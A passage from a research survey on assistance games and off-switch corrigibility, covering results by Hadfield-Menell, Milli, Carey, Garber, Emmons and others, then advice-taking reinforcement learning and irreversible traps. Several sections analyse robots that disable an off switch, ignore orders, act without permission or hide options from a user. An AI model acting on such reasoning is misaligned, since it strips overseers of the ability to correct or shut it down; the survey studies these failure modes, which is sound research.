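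*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to share information, seek it and answer questions. It also compares assistance with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward from people's judgements of its behaviour. Earlier work showed that this method can reward a system for hiding error messages, because people rate work more highly when it looks successful.

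In the paper's counterexample, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it gives −0.5 on average, so she should do nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which raises the average reward to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.

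### Once the machine has learned enough

The incentive to wait disappears as the robot becomes certain. If the robot's belief about U is normal with a mean of 2 and the human is perfectly rational, the incentive is about 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.8 when it is 4 and less than 0.01 when it is 1. At that point, a trivial loss from waiting or an occasional mistake by the human is enough to make the robot act without permission. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference, because a machine that has learned everything it can from people gains nothing more by deferring to them.

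The argument that such a robot no longer needs to defer holds only if the robot's belief is accurate. If the plan is good with probability 0.99 and the worker errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4, so the off switch makes the worker slightly worse off. But if the robot is 99% sure because of a faulty model, and such plans are good only half the time, acting is worth 0 and waiting 4.5. The robot cannot tell these two situations apart, because its belief is the same in both.

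A machine may also stop deferring before it has finished learning, because uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information, but not necessarily from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the switch is the only source of information about the reward. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the worker's calendar until it knew U, and carry out the plan only if U was positive. In the first example this is worth 6, compared with 6 − 10e for waiting, so the robot would prefer it to deferring to any human who ever made a mistake.

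### When obedience costs reward

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. The human knows the reward but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot learns about the reward from her orders.

The coffee lover from earlier values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 but chooses coffee only 73% of the time. An obedient robot earns an average of 0.73 each morning. A robot that has seen enough orders to work out what she likes can bring coffee every time and earn 1, but it has to ignore her on the 27% of mornings when she asks for tea.

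Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. In repeated decisions that don't affect one another, the best robot acts on its average estimate of θ and never gets less reward in expectation than an obedient one. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The less reliable she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

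The result is less attractive if the worker felt like tea that morning. The model has a fixed θ, so it can only treat her order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model included all the features did better than an obedient robot. A robot that was missing features could do worse, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, since the robot could learn to ignore them.

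Suppose a robot believes that people care about only one feature, the amount of coffee they get, and a person can order a small, medium or large cup. Someone who likes more coffee should order a large, and someone who likes less should order a small. No preference in the robot's model makes medium the best choice, so the robot will never bring a medium, even if the person keeps asking for it.

Milli and colleagues use this kind of failure as a warning sign. Their robot estimates θ by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the human's orders most probable. If its model is adequate, a robot that estimates θ from a single order should nearly always choose the action the human ordered. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders while checking whether this holds for each one, and it stays obedient if too many fail the check. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without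 the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that the robot ranks its actions the same way even if it is wrong about how reliable the human is. The error only scales its estimate of θ by a constant factor. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection because it also weighs the orders against a prior. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

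A robot can misjudge whether a person knows her own preferences, as well as how reliable she is. In the experiments of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human was still learning her preferences. A robot with a correct model of how she learned improved her results under all four imperfect learning strategies. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences and made only random errors could leave her worse off than if she had no help.

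### A wrong model and an off switch

A check on orders can catch some errors in a robot's model, but an off switch should also work when every other safeguard has failed. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty about the reward doesn't make an off switch this reliable, because the errors that make a robot dangerous can also remove its reason to obey.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of robots, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. These robots are still uncertain about θ and still learn about it from the human's orders, but they believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so they take it whatever she tells them.

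A faulty robot meets the harmful value of θ in 5% of cases, which contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average reward. Even with perfect decisions in all other cases, its average reward is at most −1.05. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. In off-switch game terms, the faulty robot is certain that U is positive, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting for a rational human and to do worse by waiting for an imperfect one.

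If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then, if the robot takes the risky one, order it to shut down before any harm occurs. Working robots score 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because working robots would then shut down too. Carey also considers a shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects to get by continuing. The robot then accepts the switch if avoiding it would lower its expected reward at all, but avoids it if doing so would raise that reward even slightly.

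The theorems about deference assume that the robot has the correct belief about θ, and Carey doesn't dispute them under that assumption. He objects that designers would have to get the entire prior and reward model right, even though they need the off switch in case they got something wrong. He would prefer a guarantee that depends only on one small, verifiable module. He also notes that a robot with a check like the one Milli and colleagues propose remains incorrigible when the check misses an error.

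Giving the robot a broader prior that includes the possibility of errors in its own reward function would restore some incentive to defer. But Carey argues that a machine can't feasibly reason about every possible world and value function. It would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of serious errors.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

So far the human has known everything relevant to her decision. In practice, an assistant may have read a file or seen a warning that she hasn't. Garber and colleagues extend the off-switch game to cases where each player sees only part of the situation, and find that the best assistant sometimes bypasses even a perfectly rational human.

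In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a program that works on only one of the two versions, and it knows which one, but it can't tell her. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
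|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide without knowing which program the assistant has. With version 1.0, running the program is worth −1 on average, so she should refuse. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she should agree. Overall, always waiting is worth 1 on average.

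The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs the older program without asking and waits only when it has the newer one. If the user knows this policy, she can infer from the assistant's waiting that it has the newer program, which she could not do if it always waited. She then agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible.

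Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best average reward rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two programs without asking.

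Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But when the channel is limited, adding one possible message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. These policies still maximise the shared reward, so bypassing the human is harmful only if the reward function doesn't represent what she wants. Garber and colleagues think this is a realistic concern. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice, and their model has only one round and assumes that asking carries no penalty.

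### An assistant that hides information

Private information can also lead an assistant to interfere with what the human sees. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, but it can influence her only by removing versions from the list.

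Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. A user who can't tell them apart will choose correctly a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible ones, she will always choose correctly. The best assistant therefore shows her only the compatible version, even though it could just as easily show her all four.

Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense, where the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account. If the assistant can also send her any message without penalty, it never needs to remove anything from the list. They doubt that this solves the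 problem in practice, because reading messages takes effort and people may misunderstand them.

The way people choose gives an assistant two other reasons to interfere. First, someone who picks the best option in front of her may not reveal a preference that the assistant needs to know. If she is choosing between two similar computers, the assistant might make one of them look like a different type to find out which type she prefers. This isn't necessary if she can state her preferences directly.

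The second reason is that more information can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a user is choosing between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a full manual also gives the difference in value. Suppose the user is noisily rational with β = 1. With the summary, she compares 0 with an average of 4, and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she often errs when the difference is only 1, and she earns 3.86 on average, so the assistant should give her the summary.

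Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among products in which the human sees one part of each product's value and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can steer her away from bad products by hiding them, but she then loses her own information about them. The assistant's incentive to hide products grew as it had more private information.

In all of these games, the assistant shares the human's goal. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though possibly less precise, beliefs from a list the assistant has filtered, but someone who doesn't know the policy can't tell a helpful omission from a harmful one.

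### If there is no reward function to learn

All of these results assume that each plan has a number U. *The Specification Trap* objects that people may have no utility function, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, some pairs have no correct ranking, and a machine that learns a reward function will rank pairs that the person's own values leave unranked.

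A machine that keeps several objectives and avoids ranking outcomes when those objectives conflict still has to act. *The Specification Trap* argues that any choice among the remaining options must rely on hidden weights, an arbitrary rule or a human decision. The first two don't respect the person's values, and asking her every time is impractical if the machine makes many decisions.

This objection depends on a contested view in philosophy. People choose between liberty and equality when they vote, and their choices could be evidence of a ranking, even if they find it hard to state. Berlin's defenders would reply that a person can make such a choice without believing it was the only correct one. Behaviour alone can't show which side is right, because a machine that assumes a reward function can describe almost any choice as the result of a preference plus noise.

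Part of the case for deference does not require a reward function. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot does best to wait whenever the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. This comparison requires only that the human judge whether a particular plan is acceptable, which people can often do without being able to rank all possible outcomes. When the possible gain and loss differ, the robot must also weigh the size of one against the other, which requires numbers. Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to humans who find some options incomparable and so have only a partial ranking.

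An assistant can also help people without estimating their reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence what happens next. For example, a robot might clear a blocked corridor without knowing where she intends to go. This avoids the harm that a slightly wrong reward function can cause. But empowerment is still a fixed objective, and people don't always want more influence. A worker might want fewer options, for instance, when she asks the robot to lock away her phone until her report is finished.

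The theorems about optimal pairs and regret would no longer apply, because they compare policies by the total reward they earn. Bayesian inference about θ would still help predict what people will choose or approve of, but an accurate prediction of someone's choices would no longer establish what is good for her.

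## Agents that take advice or ask for help

In older research on advice, the learner is usually like a robot that knows which drink the office worker wants but not how to get to the kitchen. It receives rewards as it acts, and needs advice only because trial and error is slow.

### A trainer who supplies actions

In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) had a trainer supply actions while the learner practised. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, Rosenstein and Barto (2002) credit them with one of the first two proposals for combining a teacher's actions with an actor-critic learner. Benbrahim and Franklin independently made the other proposal. They gave a walking robot ready-made controllers, called guardians, that modified its commands whenever the robot violated a safety or performance constraint.

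An actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor stores the policy, and the critic stores an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each state. After each step, the critic compares what happened with what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The actor shifts towards the action it has just tried if δ is positive, meaning the step went better than expected, and away from it if δ is negative.

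In Clouse and Utgoff's method, as Rosenstein and Barto describe it, the trainer's actions affect the actor only through the temporal-difference error, δ. Suppose the trainer sends a robot left, towards the kitchen, and the step earns no reward. If the critic values the current state at 0.3 and the next one at 0.5, with γ = 0.9, then δ is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15, and the robot becomes more likely to turn left. But if the critic hasn't yet learned that the kitchen is valuable and estimates the next state at 0.1, δ is −0.21, and the robot becomes less likely to turn left even though the advice was right.

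### Asking when the values are close

A trainer who can step in at any time has to watch the learner constantly. In his University of Massachusetts dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), Clouse instead had the learner decide when it needs help. (Some later papers date the dissertation to 1997.) In this setting, known as "Ask for Help", the learner has an extra action for requesting help. When it uses that action, the trainer chooses what the learner does for that step.

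The learner asks when its estimates of the action values are too close together to guide it. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit Clouse with the measure he used for this, the gap between the best and the worst action:

gap(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a).

For example, suppose a robot asks whenever the gap is below 0.10.

| Where the robot is | Left | Straight on | Right | Gap | Does it ask? |
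|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Stairwell | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.60 | No |
| Lobby with three identical lifts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |

In the stairwell, the two best actions are almost tied, but the robot doesn't ask because the gap also depends on the worst action. Not asking does little harm if the estimates are right, since either action would do.

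A weakness of the rule is that the robot will keep asking which lift to take in the lobby, even though all the lifts go to the same floor. Its estimates are equal because the choice doesn't matter, so more experience won't separate them. To avoid this, the robot would also have to track how uncertain each estimate is.

In the corridor, suppose the trainer answers "left". A learner that uses Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values, can treat this step like any other:

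Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

The number α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. If the step gives no reward and leads to a state whose best action is worth 0.8, then with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the value of "left" rises from 0.42 to 0.57. The gap is now 0.17, so next time the robot will turn left without asking.

The same update can make the robot confident for a bad reason. If it has never been beyond the corridor and values everything there at 0, following the advice lowers "left" from 0.42 to 0.21. The gap grows to 0.24, and next time the robot turns right without asking. Torrey and Taylor found that starting values matter a great deal for this reason. Learners with optimistic starting values keep trying unexplored actions and are slow to repeat the ones a teacher recommended, so Torrey and Taylor used pessimistic values in their experiments.

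Clouse's rule doesn't account for the trainer's time. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* does, by treating a question to the teacher as an action that is available in every state and has a fixed cost. The learner must weigh that cost against the benefit of the answer, both now and on later visits to the same state.

### Learning from the trainer's action directly

Rosenstein and Barto wanted the learner to benefit from a supervisor before the critic knew anything useful. They blend the two sources of control into one action,

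a = k·a_E + (1 − k)·a_S,

where a_S is the supervisor's action and a_E is the actor's own, with some random exploration added. The number k lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much control the actor has in the current state. It can depend on who is in charge of it. If the actor sets k and lowers it when it needs help, the result resembles Ask for Help. If the supervisor sets k, the supervisor decides when to step in.

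They also changed what the actor learns from. Writing a_A for the action its current policy recommends, the actor moves in proportion to

kδ(a_E − a_A) + (1 − k)(a_S − a_A).

The first term is ordinary trial-and-error learning. The second pulls the actor towards the supervisor's action, regardless of the critic's evaluation. In the earlier methods, δ multiplied this term too.

Suppose an actor would steer a ship on a heading of 10 degrees and the supervisor prefers 30. With k = 0.25 and no exploration, the ship steers 25 degrees. If the actor stores a single heading for this state and has a step size of 0.1, the update moves that heading 1.5 degrees towards the supervisor's. Under the older rule, a δ of −0.5 would move it 0.75 degrees away from the supervisor's, and a δ of zero would leave it unchanged.

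Rosenstein and Barto tested this on a simulated ship that had to reach a target through a water current. Their supervisor always steered straight at the target, which took 1,111 seconds, while the fastest route took about 537. The actor began with no control and gained more in each region of the map the more often it visited. The ship reached the target from the first trial, and its times improved rapidly over the first 100 trials and then more slowly towards the optimum.

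For comparison, they trained another learner in two stages, with 1,000 trials under full supervision followed by trial and error alone. This learner performed better once it was on its own, but it had gained nothing during the first 1,000 trials, and its total reward over the whole experiment was lower. Which method is better therefore depends on whether performance during training counts.

Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, tested the same idea on a real robot arm with seven joints. The supervisor could bring the arm to its goal but wasted effort. The combined system did worse than the supervisor for the first 10 to 20 trials, because the actor initially commanded no movement and so weakened the supervisor's commands. After 60 trials it was significantly better than the supervisor, and after 120 it used about 20% less effort, although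 each movement took slightly longer. These results are averages over only five runs.

A human can also be the supervisor. In a simulated task, a person used a mouse to guide a robot arm to put a peg in a slot. After 5 to 10 trials, the actor could propose its own movements. The actor couldn't know which slot the person had in mind, so the person still had to nudge it towards the right one. Rosenstein and Barto also warn that a supervisor's input can quickly undo what the learner has gained by trial and error.

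### Advice as a small program

Telling a robot to turn left helps in one place. A person may find it easier to state a rule that covers many situations, such as "if the coffee machine is busy and the lift is free, go to the machine downstairs".

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer watch the learner and give it advice at any time, written as instructions in a simple programming language. The learner estimates action values with a neural network. The system translates each piece of advice into new parts of this network, so the advice directly changes its value estimates and the learner can then refine the advice.

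For example, a rule with two conditions can become a new unit in the network that receives a 1 for each condition that holds and a 0 for each that doesn't. The unit gives each input a weight of 4 and subtracts 6 from the total, so the result is 2 if both conditions hold, −2 if one does and −6 if neither does. A standard squashing function turns these results into outputs of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. If the unit feeds into the value of "go downstairs" with a weight of 0.5, that value rises by 0.44 when both conditions hold and by very little otherwise.

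All these weights are ordinary network weights, so the advice is only a starting point that later rewards can change. If the machine downstairs makes bad coffee, the robot will get lower rewards than expected, and these will push the weight of 0.5 down.

Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward. It helped at whatever stage of training the observer gave it, and additional advice later brought further gains. Their method also did better than a naive way of using the same advice.

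### A teacher with a limited budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor let the teacher, rather than the student, decide when to help. The teacher is a program that has already learned the task. It can observe the student's states and actions but not its internal workings, and it can recommend an action at most n times. Torrey and Taylor study how the teacher should use these n recommendations.

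The teacher uses the same gap as Clouse, but calculates it from its own values. A small gap may show that a beginner hasn't yet learned which action is best, whereas in an experienced teacher's values it shows that the choice hardly matters. In the lobby with the identical lifts, Clouse's learner therefore asks for help, while Torrey and Taylor's teacher saves its advice.

They compare four rules for the teacher, where t is a threshold for the gap:

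| Rule | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first n states |
| Importance advising | When the gap is at least t |
| Mistake correcting | When the gap is at least t and the student has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When the gap is at least t and the teacher predicts a wrong action |

Mistake correcting requires the student to announce every action in advance. Predictive advising avoids this by training a classifier on the student's past behaviour.

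In one test, the students practised the arcade game Pac-Man for 1,000 games. The budget was 1,000 recommendations, about half the number of steps in a single well-played game. Torrey and Taylor measured how quickly the students learned by the area under their learning curves.

When teacher and student were alike, importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. For students with a simple representation of the game, predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting, even though the teacher predicted only 79% of their actions correctly. Students with a richer representation benefited significantly from every rule except early advising.

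A weaker teacher could also help a stronger student. Learners with the simple representation leveled off at about 2,600 points per game, and those with the richer one at about 3,800. Teachers with the simple representation still helped students with the richer one learn faster, as long as they used their advice on actual or predicted mistakes. The students later outperformed their teachers.

The benefits were smaller in the second test, Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The teachers predicted only about half of the students' actions correctly, and predictive advising lost its advantage. For each pair of teacher and student, Torrey and Taylor tried ten values of t and reported the best. A teacher that had to choose t in advance would probably do somewhat worse than these results suggest.

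They had considered teachers with limited knowledge in an earlier paper. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, trained their teachers for only 20 episodes, then let each one advise with a probability that depends on how much both sides have learned about the current state:

p = min(1 − c_student/(c_teacher + d), ψ).

Here c is the number of times an agent has updated its estimates for that state, d is an adjustable delay, and ψ is a maximum probability that shrinks over time. If the teacher's count is 20, the student's is 5 and d is 0, the teacher advises with probability 0.75 or ψ, whichever is lower. The teacher stops advising once the student has caught up, and it never advises about a state it has no experience of.

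In one test, which used a 20 × 20 maze from Clouse's dissertation, students with a teacher learned faster than students without one. Teachers that used the counts did about as well as teachers that gave advice at the same rate everywhere, but gave roughly a hundredth as much advice. In Mountain Car, teachers that used the counts also sped up learning significantly.

In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) point out that human teachers, unlike programs, get tired of monitoring a student, because it takes mental effort even when they say nothing. A budget that counts only recommendations ignores this effort. Clouse's learner spares the teacher from watching, but it decides when to ask for help using estimates that may be badly wrong. Amir and colleagues study strategies in which the teacher and student both help decide when the teacher gives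 advice.

### What changes when the learner sees its reward

Unlike the machine in a CIRL game, these learners observe the reward, so they can check advice against results. Suppose a trainer confuses two corridors and keeps sending the robot the wrong way. The robot loses time, but if it continues to explore, it will eventually find that the other corridor leads to the coffee. Torrey and Taylor therefore expected advice to make students learn faster, but not to change their final performance.

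A CIRL machine can't check its conclusions against an observed reward, so if it wrongly concludes that a person likes tea, only her later behaviour can correct the mistake. Given enough time, a robot could work out by itself which corridor to take, but not which drink she wants. When the learner can't see its reward, an advisor's choice of action also becomes evidence about the goal, and delegating to the advisor becomes a move in a CIRL game.

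Some advice falls between these two cases. The worker might want the robot to use the side corridor because the main one is full of people on the phone, a factor the robot's reward doesn't include. In *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, Papudesi and Huber (2003) let such advice change the reward. The designer fixes a reward for the task, and the system turns an advisor's recommendations into small bonuses for particular steps.

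A bonus that is too large can stop a robot from finishing its task. Suppose delivering coffee is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the side corridor is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to the robot without any bonuses. Going back to the lobby and entering the corridor again is worth 0.9 × (b + 0.656), where b is the bonus for entering. If b is 0.2, this comes to 0.77, so the robot does better to turn round and collect the bonus again, and it will walk in and out of the corridor forever.

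Papudesi and Huber prevent this with an upper limit on the bonus. For a single final reward R, where the corridor is worth γⁿR, the limit is

b < (1 − γ²)γⁿ⁻¹R,

or about 0.154 in the example. They derive a lower limit for penalties as well. In a simulated navigation task, a recommendation changed the robot's route, and a second one that would otherwise have created a loop did not stop it from reaching its target.

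This arrangement lets an advisor influence how the robot does the task, while the designer's reward still determines what the task is. Papudesi and Huber contrast it with a method in another 1996 publication by Clouse, in which an automated training agent sets the reward for following its advice, regardless of what the environment returns. They warn that if advisors must work out such rewards themselves, the learner may learn an unpredictable or incorrect policy.

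### Bounding the number of demonstrations

The experiments show that a little advice can help a learner a lot, but we can't tell from them how much it will need in a new task. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011) proves a bound for a teacher who gives whole demonstrations.

Some things are much easier to learn from a teacher than alone. A lock with 20 switches has about a million settings, and a learner without help may have to try them all, while one demonstration is enough to show it the right setting. But a learner can easily find out by itself how often a slippery gripper drops a cup, so demonstrating this repeatedly would waste the teacher's time.

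Walsh and colleagues combine two ways of learning a model of the environment. For things the learner can find out alone, the model may output "I don't know" instead of a prediction, but only a limited number of times. The learner treats an unknown outcome as if it led to the highest possible reward, which gives it a reason to explore. For things like the lock, the model always makes a prediction, and only the number of wrong predictions is limited. The learner assumes that an untried setting won't open the lock, so it doesn't spend a million steps trying.

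Before each episode, the learner works out its best plan under its current model and tells the teacher how much reward U it expects. The teacher knows the value V_T of its own policy and gives a demonstration only if

U < V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε,

where ε is the shortfall that the teacher will tolerate and k is a number of at least 2 that sets how accurate the learner's model must become. If the teacher's policy is worth 10, ε is 1 and k is 2, the teacher steps in when the learner expects less than 9.5.

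Suppose a learner expects to earn 12 but is about to earn 3. The teacher does nothing, because the learner will soon discover its mistake on its own. A teacher who saw only the poor result would interrupt with a demonstration that might contain nothing the learner needed. If the learner expects 4, however, it believes nothing better is possible and won't look for an alternative.

The rule guarantees that every demonstration is informative. The learner has chosen the plan it rates highest, so it must value the teacher's policy at no more than U, well below what that policy really earns. Its model must therefore be wrong about some part of the teacher's route, and the demonstration is likely to reveal the error.

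The rule also ensures that the learner doesn't do badly for long without help. When the teacher stays silent, U is close to V_T or above it. If the learner then earns roughly what it expects, it is within ε of the teacher; otherwise, its own experience improves the model.

Walsh and colleagues bound the number of episodes that include a demonstration. With probability 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure, this number grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the number of pessimistic mistakes, which are errors that make the learner undervalue some policy. Between demonstrations, the number of steps on which the learner is more than ε worse than the teacher is also at most polynomial. The proof assumes that the learner sees every reward, that its model can represent the environment, and that the teacher can start a demonstration from the learner's own starting state.

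In one experiment, learners had to stack blocks without knowing when each action was possible or how often it succeeded. A learner that only explored spent a very long time on the first problem. One that relied on the teacher for everything kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes. A learner that combined exploration with teaching needed only one demonstration in 28 of 30 runs, then worked out the success rates by itself.

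In another case, the teacher was good at hunting a monster but ignored the berries, which were also worth points. The combined learner learned to hunt from the teacher and discovered the berries by itself, so it outperformed the teacher. An inverse reinforcement learner might have inferred from the same demonstrations that the berries were worthless.

### Bounding the number of surprises

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh (2017) bound the number of times a machine surprises a person while carrying out a sequence of tasks for her. The machine knows how each task's environment works and is told part of the reward, but the person also has unwritten preferences θ that stay the same from task to task. If the machine's policy is more than ε worse than the best one, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done.

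Suppose a robot can save time by cutting through an open-plan office, but this disturbs a worker there. The time saved is worth a known amount between 0 and 1 that varies from day to day. The disturbance subtracts a fixed amount θ, also between 0 and 1, which the robot doesn't know. The robot estimates θ as the midpoint of the values that are still possible. The estimate is 0.5 at first, so the robot takes the shortcut on a day when the time saved is worth 0.6. If the worker objects, θ must be above 0.6, and the robot can discard more than half of the range. Every surprise removes at least half of the remaining range. With ε = 0.01, the robot can surprise her at most six times, however many days it works there.

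The argument is similar with several unknown preferences. Let c be the machine's current estimate of θ, and let x_R and x_H be the feature totals of the machine's choice and the person's. The machine's choice looked at least as good under c, but the person's is better under θ. The known part of the reward cancels when we combine these two facts, which leaves

(θ − c)·(x_H − x_R) > 0.

Each surprise rules out all the candidates on one side of a plane through the current estimate, c. If c is near the middle of the remaining candidates, a surprise always eliminates a substantial share of them. Amin, Jiang and Singh enclose the candidates in an ellipsoid and use its centre as the estimate. For d unknown preferences, this limits the number of surprises to at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary chooses the tasks. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about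 d log(1/ε) surprises.

The machine never has to identify θ exactly, which might be impossible because inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous. An ambiguity does no harm unless it affects a task, in which case it leads to a surprise that provides the missing evidence.

The guarantee requires the person to notice every serious error and respond with a demonstration that is optimal for her. In the simplest version, the demonstration also reveals the average feature totals of her policy, which a single run only approximates.

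The bound also counts every surprise equally, however serious. Interrupting the worker six times is acceptable if the robot learns when to take a longer route, but keeping the total to six would help little if the first mistake was irreversible.

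## Irreversible mistakes and guarantees for agents that can ask

A robot that disturbs a worker by taking a shortcut can take the longer route the next day, but if it falls down the stairs, it may never be able to deliver a cup again.

A trap is a state from which an agent can never regain the long-run reward it has lost. It need not be fatal. If a robot locks itself in a storeroom where it can still do 90% of its work, it loses a tenth of its reward at every later step. Spilling a cup is not a trap, because the robot loses a few minutes and then carries on as before.

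### Why no learner can manage alone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. In one environment, the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is a. The agent hasn't yet seen anything that tells the environments apart, so p is the same in both. The agent falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, and one of these numbers must be at least 1/2. In that environment, the agent loses on average about half of the reward that the optimal policy would earn. The first step reveals which environment the agent is in, but by then it may already be in the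 trap.

Learning theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. No learner can guarantee this in both environments.

Refusing to experiment doesn't help either. If the agent could also wait and earn 0.5 per step, waiting forever would give up half of the available reward, and trying a or b later would be the same gamble. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action might be too good to neglect or too bad to risk, and the agent can't tell which.

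### How most guarantees avoid the problem

Many regret bounds assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode, as in the episodic setting described at the beginning. If an episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that falls down the stairs loses at most 100 steps of reward. Other bounds assume a "communicating" environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always climb back up.

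Another approach is to redefine regret so that it compares the agent's actions only with the best actions from the states it has actually reached. Suppose a robot falls into a trap in the first of 1,000 steps and earns nothing afterwards. Its regret under the ordinary definition is about 1,000 steps of reward. Under the new definition, its regret after the fall is zero, because no action it could take in the trap would earn more.

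Kosoy points out that algorithms with forgiving guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. For example, suppose a robot takes a random action 1% of the time, and a quarter of these actions would make it fall when it is at the top of the stairs. It then has a 92% chance of falling within 1,000 visits. Such accidents may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft, where the agent may still have to explore if the simulator left out important details.

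Designers can also give the agent enough knowledge to stay safe. Plaut and colleagues describe methods that start with a list of catastrophic actions, or with one safe policy and regular resets. Someone has to write this knowledge down, even though much of what people know about safety is intuitive. Kosoy instead proposes letting a person supply the knowledge while the agent learns.

### A sane advisor

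Kosoy uses Clouse's "Ask for Help" setting and calls a request for help "delegation". After delegating a step, the agent sees the advisor's action and the new state.

The agent knows how much reward each state gives, but not how its actions change the state or how the advisor chooses. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing both unknowns, and gives them equal probability. One of the hypotheses must be true.

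The advisor must be "sane", which means that two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the long-run reward still available, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed number ε. Optimal here means best for an agent that plans far enough ahead.

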